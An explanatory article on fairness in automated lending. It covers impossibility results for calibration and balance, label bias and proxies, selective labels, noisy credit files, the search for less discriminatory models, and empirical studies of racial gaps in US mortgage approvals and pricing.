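The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who repay and y the average score of people who default. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so

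(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

With base rates of 10% and 20%, x has to equal both 0.111 × (1 − y) and 0.25 × (1 − y). That is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, so every defaulter must score 1 and every reliable borrower must score 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and there is no conflict.

The proof applies to scores from any source, including a loan officer's guesses, a neural network, and a model that uses group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to perfect prediction or the groups' base rates are close to equal. When base rates differ, giving both groups the same average score conflicts with calibration, and also with the two balance conditions taken together.

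### Accuracy and the total amount of unfairness

The theorem says that a real score will fail at least one condition, but not by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out the size of the failure. Their result applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated for each group:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × group difference

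Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the gap between their default rates among people with the same score. Each gap is averaged across outcomes or scores, with more weight on those that are common and that both groups share. The mean squared error is the average of (outcome − score)², counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. The group difference is Group 2's share of the defaulters minus its share of the people who repaid.

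In the lending example, Group 2 makes up 66.7% of those who default and 47.1% of those who repay, so the group difference is 0.196. Suppose the lender knows nothing about individuals and gives everyone a score of 0.15, the overall default rate. The mean squared error is then 0.1275 and the total is 0.025. The total comes entirely from miscalibration, because people with the same score default at 10% in one group and 20% in the other.

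The lender can now use the ratings in the table and score each person by the overall default rate for their rating, which is 0.5 for a bad risk and about 0.073 for a good one. The mean squared error then falls to 0.101 and the total to 0.0197. Of that total, 0.0122 is miscalibration among people rated good risks, and 0.0075 comes from the unequal false positive rates. A perfect model would bring the total to zero.

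The group difference depends on who defaults, not on the model. So for a given population, total unfairness shrinks only when the score becomes more accurate. A fairness adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged moves unfairness from one measure to another, and one that makes the score less accurate increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and overall fairness improve together here, although improving one measure may still reduce accuracy.

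They tested this on four standard datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit, with four kinds of model. As they gave the models more information, the errors shrank and the total fell about as the formula predicts. They then tried fairness methods from two widely used software libraries. Methods that improved one measure tended to worsen another and reduce accuracy, so the total grew. On the COMPAS data, penalizing unequal scores among people who reoffended shifted the imbalance among people who didn't reoffend so much that it reversed.

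The total can be small even when the individual gaps are large, because the formula adds positive and negative gaps, which can cancel out. For example, a score that treats Group 2 too harshly in one respect and too leniently in another could have a total of zero. Accuracy is also measured against recorded outcomes, and Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that their measures can miss unfairness in how those outcomes were recorded.

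An imperfect score can also be both calibrated and balanced, even though the groups' average outcomes differ, when the outcome is not a simple yes or no, such as the share of a loan that a borrower repays. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example. A lender that predicts losses in dollars may therefore have more room to meet both measures than one that predicts default, but only if its data have a structure that allows it.

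### What the measures would have cost a lender in 2003

Hardt and colleagues estimated what several of these measures would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They treated people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed the lender makes money on borrowers whose risk of default is below 18%, which corresponds to a FICO score of 620, the usual cut-off for prime loans. For this lender, approving a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing a reliable borrower.

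| Policy | How the lender sets the cut-off | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | The most profitable cut-off for each racial group | 100% |
| Race blind | One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of reliable borrowers qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | As above, and the same share of defaulters qualifies in each group | 80.2% |
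| Demographic parity | The same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everyone, reliable Black borrowers were much less likely to qualify than reliable white or Asian borrowers. Demographic parity reversed this pattern.

Equalised odds cost the lender far more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default better for white people than for other groups. To equalise both error rates, the lender has to judge every group as inaccurately as the one whose defaults the scores predict worst. It also has to use a lottery for applicants whose scores fall between two cut-offs, so two people of the same race with the same score can get different decisions.

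Hardt and colleagues favour equal opportunity partly because of the incentives it gives lenders. Under a race-blind rule, a lender loses little by predicting badly for a small group, but reliable applicants in that group are refused loans. Equal opportunity makes the lender bear the loss from bad predictions, which it can reduce by collecting better data.

These percentages do not predict what a lender would lose today. They come from a simulation with a simple profit formula and scores more than twenty years old. Hardt and colleagues counted defaults on any account because the higher rate made the differences between policies easier to see. The risk of default on a new loan at the same cut-off was only about 2%. Every policy except the race-blind one also uses a person's race to set the cut-off, which a real lender is not allowed to do.

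### Which measure matters most?

Some scholars think error rates matter most, because they describe what happens to people. The law professor Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal predictive value concerns what a decision-maker should believe about someone, whereas fairness is usually about how to treat them. She suggests comparing the ratio of false positive to false negative rates between groups, and regards a difference as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof. In Broward County the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which means COMPAS erred towards severity with Black defendants and towards leniency with white defendants. Atif and Giudici cite researchers who consider error rates particularly suitable for credit scoring, where the two kinds of mistake have very different costs.

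*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) argues that error rates are a poor test of equal treatment. In law and economics, according to the paper, equal treatment usually means applying the same standard to everyone. A lender's standard shows in its decisions about applicants near the cut-off between approval and refusal, but a false positive rate also depends on applicants far from the cut-off. Two groups can therefore face the same cut-off and still have different error rates, because their members' risks are distributed differently. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

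The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a similar case in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), with a thought experiment about people who hold biased coins. Suppose half the coins in Room A land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, while in Room B the chances are 60% and 40%. In each room, half of all tosses land heads, so the base rates are equal. Someone who knows each coin's bias predicts heads whenever heads is more likely. Among the coins that land tails, that person wrongly predicted heads for 10% in Room A and 40% in Room B. No one could predict better, and the predictions don't depend on the room. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates do not in themselves make a prediction unfair. Of the eleven group measures he considers, he thinks only calibration might be necessary for fairness.

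The argument is convincing for coins, but a lender does not know each applicant's true chance of default. It knows only how often people with similar files defaulted, and its information may be worse for some groups than for others. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the measures are not necessary for every system, but argues that Hedden's case does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. Hedden also limits his claim to predictions and says that people can use a fair prediction unfairly, so his conclusion is compatible with Hellman's view that error rates matter for how people are treated.

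Calibration is also a weak safeguard by itself. Suppose that in every racial group in a postcode, half the residents have a 5% chance of default and half have a 25% chance. A lender could ignore everything but the postcode and score them all at 15%. That score is perfectly calibrated, but with a cut-off of 10% the lender would refuse every resident, including those with a 5% risk. If most residents belong to a minority, the lender could use this calibrated score to exclude that minority. Sharad Goel, who worked with Corbett-Davies, acknowledges in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that calibration gives little assurance of equitable decisions. He prefers to treat people with similar risks alike.

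The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes a different requirement, base rate tracking, under which the groups' average scores should differ by exactly as much as their base rates do. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, a paper on applying the idea to the COMPAS score, Eva considers this necessary for fairness and thinks the weaker form of calibration is not enough.

Suppose, for example, that low-risk borrowers score 0.1 and 10% of them default, while high-risk borrowers score 0.6 and only 30% default. If these rates are the same in both groups, the score meets the weaker form of calibration. But if 10% of Group 1 and 50% of Group 2 are high-risk, the groups' default rates are 12% and 20%, while their average scores are 0.15 and 0.35. The score exaggerates the difference between the groups, and a lender that used it to set interest rates would overcharge a far larger share of Group 2.

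*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking also conflicts with balance except in the same two cases, perfect prediction and equal base rates. Because base rate tracking is a weaker condition than strict calibration, this theorem is more general than the one by Kleinberg and colleagues. However, *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) identifies another weakened form of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with balance.

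Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, doubt that the conflict matters much in practice, because they argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They let the false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value each differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points, and found many possible combinations of the three when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

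The three requirements are harder to meet together when outcomes are rare, as defaults usually are. Bell and colleagues found fewer selections that met all three with base rates of 10% and 20% than with 40% and 50%. In one of their tests, on Ukrainian school exam results, the base rates were only 4% for girls and 11% for boys, yet no selection of pupils met all three requirements. They also already knew the outcomes when they searched for these selections. A lender has to choose before it knows who will repay, so it may not be able to find a suitable selection even where one exists.

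A 5-point tolerance can also allow a large relative gap between groups. In the lending example, suppose the lender changes Group 2's predictive value to 55% and its false negative rate to 45%. Its false positive rate falls from 15% to 11.25%, so all three measures are within 5 points of Group 1's. But reliable borrowers in Group 2 are still about 1.7 times as likely to get a bad-risk rating as those in Group 1. For rare errors, a limit on the ratio of the groups' error rates would be a stricter test than a limit on the difference.

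### What the measures leave out about one applicant

A lender can meet any of these measures and still treat a particular applicant unfairly. In the table, the model wrongly rates 120 of the 800 reliable borrowers in Group 2 as bad risks. If the lender picked a different 120 by lottery, every figure in the table would stay the same. The lender could also refuse one woman because of her race and approve another because of hers, and the two decisions could cancel out in the approval rate. (A later section takes up the conflict between group measures and treating similar people alike.)

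A refused applicant usually can't find out whether she is a false positive, because that depends on whether she would have repaid a loan she never received.

Hardt and colleagues proved a more basic limit, using two imaginary scores. One combines an applicant's financial record with her group membership. The other uses only her wealth, which affects her chance of repaying and happens to differ between groups. They chose the numbers so that each combination of score, outcome and group is as common in one case as in the other. Every group measure therefore has the same value for both scores, even though changing an applicant's recorded group would change only the first score. To tell the cases apart, someone has to examine what the inputs mean and how the model uses them.

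## How does biased historical data produce biased loan decisions?

A model that never sees an applicant's race can still treat racial groups differently, because it learns from past decisions, loans and credit files. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each apply to a lender. Each applicant has a score from 1 to 10, with 100 people from each group at every score. Only people with a score of 3 or more would repay, so each group has 800 reliable borrowers. Past loan officers required a score of at least 3 from people in Group A but at least 5 from people in Group B. They therefore approved 800 people in Group A and 600 in Group B, and the 200 reliable borrowers they refused were all in Group B.

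### Learning from past approvals

Suppose the lender trains a model to predict from each past applicant's score and group whether an officer approved the loan. All 2,000 records fit one rule, that Group A applicants need a score of at least 3 for approval and Group B applicants need at least 5. If the next 2,000 applicants resemble the last, the model will approve 800 from Group A and 600 from Group B, just as the officers did.

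The lender may not notice anything wrong, because the model's decisions match the officers' every time. A different model that approved everyone with a score of 3 or more would make no mistakes about repayment, but it would match only 1,800 of the 2,000 past decisions. If the lender measured accuracy against those decisions, this model would score 90% and the one that matches the officers would score 100%.

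This is label bias, the same problem that arrest records cause for COMPAS. The label reflects a loan officer's opinion of the borrower rather than the borrower's behavior. The mortgage data that US lenders must publish have this problem because they show who got a loan but not who repaid it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), which used the 2019 data, points out that a model trained on such decisions learns the racial bias along with the approval criteria.

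Repayment is a better label, but a gap in repayment rates can have two different causes. Women might really repay less often, for example because discrimination at work has lowered their pay. Or they might repay as often as men while the bank's records show otherwise. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates both cases for a lender. When the records were wrong, only two of the remedies it tested worked: leaving sex out of the model, and adjusting the decisions afterwards until men and women had equal approval rates. The other remedies failed because they also relied on the wrong records. Leaving sex out probably works only if the remaining inputs reveal little about it. (A later section covers proofs that allow for wrong labels.)

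### How postcode can replace race

If the lender deletes group membership from the data and trains on approvals again, the model cannot distinguish the 200 approvals from the 200 refusals at scores of 3 and 4. It has to treat all 400 people alike, so the gap between the groups disappears. But if it refuses them all, 200 reliable people in Group A lose their loans too.

Adding postcode brings most of the gap back. Suppose 90% of Group A live in the north of the city and 90% of Group B in the south, whatever their scores. The past decisions on people with a score of 3 or 4 then look like this:

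| | Approved (all Group A) | Refused (all Group B) | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| South | 20 | 180 | 10% |

The model learns to approve these scores in the north and refuse them in the south. It now approves 780 people in Group A and 620 in Group B, a gap of 160 instead of 200. It also refuses 20 reliable people in Group A because they live in the south. Postcode is unrelated to repayment in this example, and the model uses it only because it helps predict the officers' decisions.

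US lenders try to catch such proxies before deploying a model. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about the process. Reviewers ask whether each input has an intuitive link to creditworthiness, then measure how closely it correlates with a protected attribute. A former regulator described green, yellow and red lists of variables, with the red ones banned.

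Reviewing inputs one at a time can miss those that reveal little about race separately but a lot together. A flexible model can find such combinations. However, *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) cites earlier research which found that the variables in typical credit scores do not act as proxies for race or ethnicity. The risk may be greater for newer kinds of data, which have not been tested for as long.

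### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

The lender can avoid copying its officers' decisions by training the model on repayment instead. In the example, its 1,400 old loans were all repaid, including 200 to people in Group A with scores of 3 or 4. A model that ignores group and postcode will predict that people with these scores will repay, so it will also approve those in Group B. This removes the officers' double standard, and each group gets 800 loans.

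This works only because the officers had lent to somebody with those scores, and because a 3 or a 4 means the same in both groups. If the officers had required a 5 from everyone, the lender would have no record of anyone with a 3 or 4 repaying. It would keep refusing 200 reliable people in each group and couldn't detect the mistake from its data.

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and it can affect most of a lender's applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub granted 53,367 of 390,644 applications, and 8,644 of those loans (16%) ended in default. The default rate for all applicants could have been anywhere from 2%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if every one of them would have defaulted. Nearly half of all applicants had a credit score below 660, and LendingClub lent to none of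 them, so it has no repayment records for people with scores that low.

Lenders often respond with reject inference: they estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid and add the estimates to the training data. In its simplest form, the lender fills in the missing outcomes using a model of its accepted borrowers, which adds no new evidence about the people it refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that these estimated outcomes can amplify existing bias.

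More careful versions allow that officers may have known something that is not in the file. For example, an officer may have rightly refused someone with a good file after a worrying phone call. To correct for this, a statistician needs a characteristic that predicts repayment but did not directly influence the officer's decision.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, doubts that lenders' data contain a shadow variable, meaning one that affects repayment but not the lender's decision. He reexamined a 2013 study he had co-written about a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The study used the number of months applicants had lived at their current address as its shadow variable. This had no detectable effect on the bank's decisions, but Bücker found none on repayment either. It scored 0.33 on a test where he looks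 for at least 10. The corrected estimates therefore rested on about as much information as 154 applications would provide.

Bücker found none of the bank's other 12 characteristics suitable, nor any of the six he checked in 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014. He thinks this is unavoidable because a lender will use any characteristic that helps predict default, so the characteristics that predict repayment also influence its decisions. He also reports that Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model with reject inference, overall accuracy can rise while the model misses more and more of the cases it is supposed to find.

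A lender can get real evidence by approving some applicants it would normally refuse. If it lends to 20 people in Group B with scores of 3 or 4 and all 20 repay, it learns that it was wrong to refuse such applicants. If it also lends to 20 people with scores of 1 or 2 and all 20 default, it loses money but learns where the cut-off belongs. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a lender that never experiments can settle on a cut-off that is too high and approve too few minority applicants. It proposes limiting the experiments to control their cost. Still, the lender takes the losses now and may wait years for the benefit, and borrowers who default end up with worse credit records.

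### Who gains from a more flexible model?

A more accurate model can still widen the gap between groups. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used traditional statistical models and machine learning to predict defaults on US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated competitive mortgage market, machine learning also increased the differences in interest rates, both between groups and within them.

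Loan decisions can be biased even when the data contain no errors. Suppose a simple model assigns each of 100 applicants a 10% chance of default. A more flexible model assigns 60 of them a 5% chance and the other 40 a 17.5% chance. The average is still 10%, but a lender with a 12% cut-off now refuses 40 people it used to approve. If those 40 include 12 of the 20 minority applicants and 28 of the 80 majority applicants, the lender refuses 60% of the minority and 35% of the majority.

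Fuster and colleagues considered two explanations for the unequal effect. A flexible model might be better at finding real patterns in default, such as a risk that rises steeply only at very low incomes. Or it might predict default by using other inputs as a proxy for the borrower's race. A proxy for race adds nothing to a model that already includes race, so comparing models with and without race helps to separate the two explanations. The researchers attributed most of the effect to better pattern-finding.

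If that is right, removing proxies would do little about this gap. Whether the gap is unfair depends on the measure. The flexible model in the example estimates each person's risk more accurately, which by Elzayn and Goldin's formula should reduce the total of miscalibration and imbalance, but it also moves approval rates further apart. A lender that checks only approval rates would reject this more accurate model, but the people who lost their loans would be overlooked if the lender checked only accuracy.

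### Thin and noisy files

The flexible model can improve only if the files contain enough information to tell people apart, and some groups have less informative files than others. Blattner and Nelson tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. They used TransUnion credit reports from 2009 to 2017 for 50 million Americans, linked to data on their addresses, homes and mortgage lenders.

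To include refused applicants, they checked whether those people fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. This was possible because more than 90% of applicants had some other loan or card. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is how often the score ranked a person who repaid above one who defaulted. By this measure, the score was 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

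Blattner and Nelson tested whether the accuracy gap arises because the model has fewer minority borrowers to learn from and cannot use race. They built their own models from the files of 364,979 applicants, with up to 219 variables. They trained a separate model for each group, and they also gave the smaller group's records more weight so that both groups had equal influence. Neither change had much effect on the gap, with either logistic regression or machine learning.

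Differences in the length, contents and default history of credit files accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. The AUC, a measure of accuracy, was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Scores were also less accurate for people with a serious past default. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default.

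The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no default on their files. Some of them may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict. Unrecorded payment problems could also contribute. Blattner and Nelson cite a study that found lenders postponed payments more often for low-income borrowers and in areas with more minority residents.

Noise can cost a reliable borrower her loan even if the score is right on average. A sensible lender gives less weight to an unreliable score and more to the average for similar applicants. Blattner and Nelson's model of lending uses the standard formula:

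estimate = average + w × (score − average), where w = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for one group and 1.1 for the other. The second is 2.2 times the first, the ratio they estimated between minority and other applicants. The weight w is then 0.80 for the first group and 0.45 for the second. An applicant whose score is 2 points above her group's average gets an estimate 1.6 points above it in the first group, but 0.9 in the second. If the lender requires an estimate at least 1 point above average, it approves the first applicant and refuses the second.

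In this example, 16% of people in each group truly meet the requirement, but the lender approves 13% of the first group and 7% of the second. If the cut-off were below the average, noise would raise the second group's approval rate instead. A real lender can't use race to set the weight, but it can see when an applicant's credit file is thin.

Blattner and Nelson then estimated what would happen if credit scores were equally precise for everyone. In their model, lenders approve about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of other applicants. With equal precision, the minority approval rate rises by 8 percentage points, which closes about half of the gap. Nearly half of that gain comes from lenders no longer refusing creditworthy applicants. The improvement for low-income applicants is smaller.

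These figures depend on several assumptions, including perfect competition between lenders. The data also treat all minorities as one group, with membership guessed from each person's name and address. But the finding that better modelling barely helps does not depend on the model of lending, and it matters for lenders hoping to fix the problem with software.

If the credit files are the problem, adding alternative data, such as bank statements or rent payments, should help, but the evidence so far is mixed. When Blattner and Nelson let their simulated lenders see only the credit score, wrongful refusals became more unequal, so additional information does seem to protect disadvantaged applicants. But when they added payday loan records to their own default models, the accuracy gap did not shrink. Payday borrowers often already have missed payments on their ordinary credit files.

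New types of data also don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scorecard for small Malaysian businesses that uses their bank statements. The scorecard was built from approved applicants, then tested on 264 that the lender had refused. It rated 256 of them high risk, 8 medium and none low. *AI-BAAM* treats this as evidence that the refusals were not arbitrary, but the scorecard's agreement with the lender proves little because the data used to build it included no repayment outcomes for refused businesses.

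### How refusals affect later decisions

A refusal also affects the next application. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a simple model of this, adapted from a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues. In the model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 20 points to a credit score and defaulting subtracts 80. The 200 reliable people in Group B whom the officers refused would each have gained 20 points from a loan, as people in Group A with the same file did. After five loans, a person in Group A is 100 points ahead of someone in Group B who was equally reliable at the start but was refused each time. The next lender may then refuse the person in Group B without any prejudice, because the two records really do differ.

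Refused applicants also have fewer accounts and shorter credit histories, so their scores stay noisy. Blattner and Nelson call this persistence "credit score hysteresis". They propose it to explain how unequal credit continues over time, but their study did not follow people through repeated refusals.

Approving more people does not always help, because loans can also harm borrowers. With the same numbers, a borrower who has a 90% chance of repaying gains 10 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 10. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lender that starts out approving two groups at equal rates, and so would pass a fairness test at launch. If more borrowers in one group default, their scores fall and fewer of them qualify later, so the gap in approval rates grows. How fast it grows depends on the default penalty and the lender's cut-off, which makes it hard to predict before launch.

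### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders can also keep the same data and look for a different model. Many models can predict default about equally well and still disagree about individual applicants. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, because of this, when a model burdens one group more than another, there is nearly always a similarly accurate model with a smaller disparity.

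In practice the search is often short. Most of the people Black and colleagues asked about it described "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the gap has shrunk. In the two-group example, dropping postcode would work. But if the file also recorded which branch each person used, and people used the one nearest home, the retrained model could rely on branch instead. One engineer told the researchers that the method no longer works for complex models. A few lenders do much more, building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

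Even a thorough search needs a reliable way to compare candidate models. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) found that definitions of a less discriminatory model have fundamental problems unless the models are tested on data set aside for that purpose. The fairest of several thousand candidates may owe part of its advantage to luck, and that part will not carry over to new applicants.

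Wrong labels can also make the search reject the right model. In the two-group example, the model that treats both groups correctly matches only 90% of the officers' past decisions, so it falls far outside a 2% tolerance. One lender in the interviews compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and treats a model as low-risk if it does not make the difference worse. A model that reproduces any bias already in the default records would pass that check.

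Reweighting can fail for a similar reason. A common version weights the records so that both groups have the same approval rate in the training data. In this example, each refusal in Group B counts as 0.75 of a record and each approval in Group A as 0.875. If the model isn't given group or postcode, this is just enough to make it approve applicants with scores of 3 and 4. If it is given postcode, it still refuses applicants in the south with those scores, because only 11% of their reweighted records are approvals.

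*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 methods for making models fairer, including several that repair the training data. When errors were introduced into that data, methods that act before or during training often missed their fairness targets. Methods that adjust the finished decisions were less affected, but most of them need to know each person's group, and a US lender can't use race to decide on a loan. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a large online lender, found that risk scores meant different things for different groups. Adding race and sex to the risk model would have corrected this, but it would also have broken fair lending law.

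As a precaution, many lenders keep racial data away from the people who build their models. An engineer told Black and colleagues that if a model failed a fairness test, its modellers would be told to change it but not shown the test results. Executives can also reject a fairer model because of its cost. According to one vendor, some modellers would turn down an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard measure of accuracy because the original scored 0.50, though lenders let models decline by more than that before retraining them for other reasons.

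Lenders outside the mortgage business usually don't know their applicants' race, so they estimate it from surname and address. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues tested the standard method on small-business loans and found large errors for Black Americans, which made the measured racial gaps in approval 43% too small. A true gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as less than 6, so a lender that looks for a fairer model only when the measured gap is large might never look for one.

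## How unequal are automated loan decisions in practice?

In 2018 and 2019, US lenders refused about 18% of Black mortgage applicants and 8% of white applicants, according to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024). Those figures alone don't show that lenders treated anyone differently because of race, since the applicants' finances also differed. For example, the average credit score of Black applicants was about 40 points lower. Researchers can investigate further by comparing real applicants after adjusting for credit risk, or by sending a lending system pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of race or sex.

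### What each method can show

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and 100 people in Group A but 300 in Group B have a low credit score. The lender refuses 40% of people with low scores and 5% of everyone else, whichever group they belong to. It therefore refuses 8.5% of Group A and 15.5% of Group B, a gap of 7 percentage points. Among people with similar scores, the gap is zero.

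The right answer depends on whether the question is about disparate treatment or disparate impact. US lawyers use the first term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and the second for using a neutral rule that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. Zero is the right answer for disparate treatment, because the example contains none. But if the scores had nothing to do with repayment, the lender's rule would leave Group B 7 points behind for no good reason, and adjusting for the score would hide this. Leaving a variable out can cause the opposite mistake. If the lender also checks savings and the data don't include them, a difference in savings will look like a difference in treatment.

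A paired test avoids this problem. If a system approves an application under one name and refuses the same application under another, the difference is due to the name and not to unrecorded risk. The best-known model for such tests is a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers made-up résumés with typically Black or white names.

But testers usually make up some or all of the file, so a paired test doesn't show how often real applicants lose loans. A name can suggest social class as well as race. The test also can't detect a proxy that stays the same in both files, so the toy scorecard without its race term would pass every paired test even if the lender added a large penalty for living in certain postcodes.

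The two methods can give very different results when applied to the software behind most US mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each provide a program that recommends whether to approve an application. So does the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans, many of them to people with lower credit scores or small down payments. These programs are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, so changing an applicant's race would not change the recommendation. Yet Bhutta and colleagues calculate that if lenders had simply followed the recommendations, the gap between the refusal rates for Black and white applicants would still have been about 9 percentage points.

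### How much of the refusal gap does credit risk explain?

Until recently, researchers had trouble adjusting for risk at all. Popick (2022), in *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?*, explains that before 2018 the data US lenders had to report did not include credit scores, debt relative to income, or the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Bhutta and colleagues used a confidential version of the newer data, with nearly 9 million applications for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. The gap shrank as they adjusted for more factors:

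| Adjusted for | Black–white gap in refusals | Hispanic–white gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also credit score, debt, loan size, income, county, lender and other factors | 2 points | 1 point |

Recorded risk factors and the other adjustments account for more than three-quarters of the Black–white gap. The remaining 2 points amount to about one in nine refusals of Black applicants. Munnell and colleagues, using similarly detailed data from the early 1990s, found an unexplained gap of about 8 points, so lenders seem to have improved.

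Bhutta and colleagues think even 2 points overstates the discrimination. The approval software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for white applicants who looked the same in their data. Since the software ignores race and uses some facts missing from the data, such as savings, they infer that the Black applicants were slightly riskier in ways the data didn't show.

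Bhutta and colleagues also compared the 100 largest lenders. They rated each lender's strictness by how often it refused white applicants with a given set of risk factors. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps (the correlation was 0.63 for Black applicants), and the least strict had almost none. In a set of 48 lenders, borrowers from the stricter ones fell behind on payments less often. They conclude that strict lenders set high standards on things the data don't record, and that fewer minority applicants met those standards.

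This is plausible, but the pattern could also arise because a lender that refuses more people has more chances to refuse them unequally. The correlation was also 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.5 for Hispanic applicants, although the software had detected almost no hidden difference in risk for either group. Lenders may use information that the software doesn't, but the evidence for hidden risk is weaker for these two groups than for Black applicants.

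A critic could accept the 2-point figure and still think the larger gap is unfair, because Bhutta and colleagues measure only disparate treatment. They acknowledge that discrimination elsewhere, such as in employment, may have lowered some applicants' credit scores. They also note that lenders often set stricter standards than the government's software requires, which may be hard to justify when the government takes most of the credit risk. If a lender gave minority applicants less help with paperwork, their files would look worse, and the adjustment would count that difference as risk. Bhutta and colleagues found no sign that lenders understated minority borrowers' incomes more often, but they found that minority borrowers received poorer service.

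Other estimates depend on what the researchers adjusted for. Two earlier studies put the gap at 7 percentage points or more, but neither adjusted for credit scores. Popick, who had credit scores for 2020, found that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants 2 to 3 points more often than similar white applicants, according to CU Times' *Expanded HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities Persist in Mortgage Lending* (2022). A newer study, *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, finds that minority applicants have less access to loans than otherwise identical white applicants, even when they apply to the same bank and the same loan officer.

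### Do minority borrowers pay more?

The best-known evidence on prices comes from *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), which examines loans on which the lender bears little of the default risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee the mortgages they buy, and charge for that risk mainly according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both, the lender has little reason to charge one of them more for risk.

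Bartlett and colleagues nevertheless found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than white borrowers with equivalent risk, both on these loans and on FHA loans. They estimate that the extra interest costs Black and Latino borrowers more than $450 million a year. The gaps were largest in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, which is consistent with lenders charging more where borrowers shop around less.

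The main objection is that the interest rate is only part of a loan's price. Borrowers can usually pay an upfront charge, called discount points, to get a lower rate. On a $200,000 loan, one point costs $2,000. If a white borrower buys a point and a Black borrower doesn't, the Black borrower will pay a higher rate even if the lender offered both the same choice.

*Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2020) used combined data on rates, points (upfront payments that lower the rate) and fees. According to *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown* (Hollier, 2020), Black and Hispanic borrowers paid rates 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points higher, but they also paid fewer points, which offset the difference. Bhutta and Hizmo found that lenders offered minority and white borrowers the same combinations of points and rates, and charged them the same total fees.

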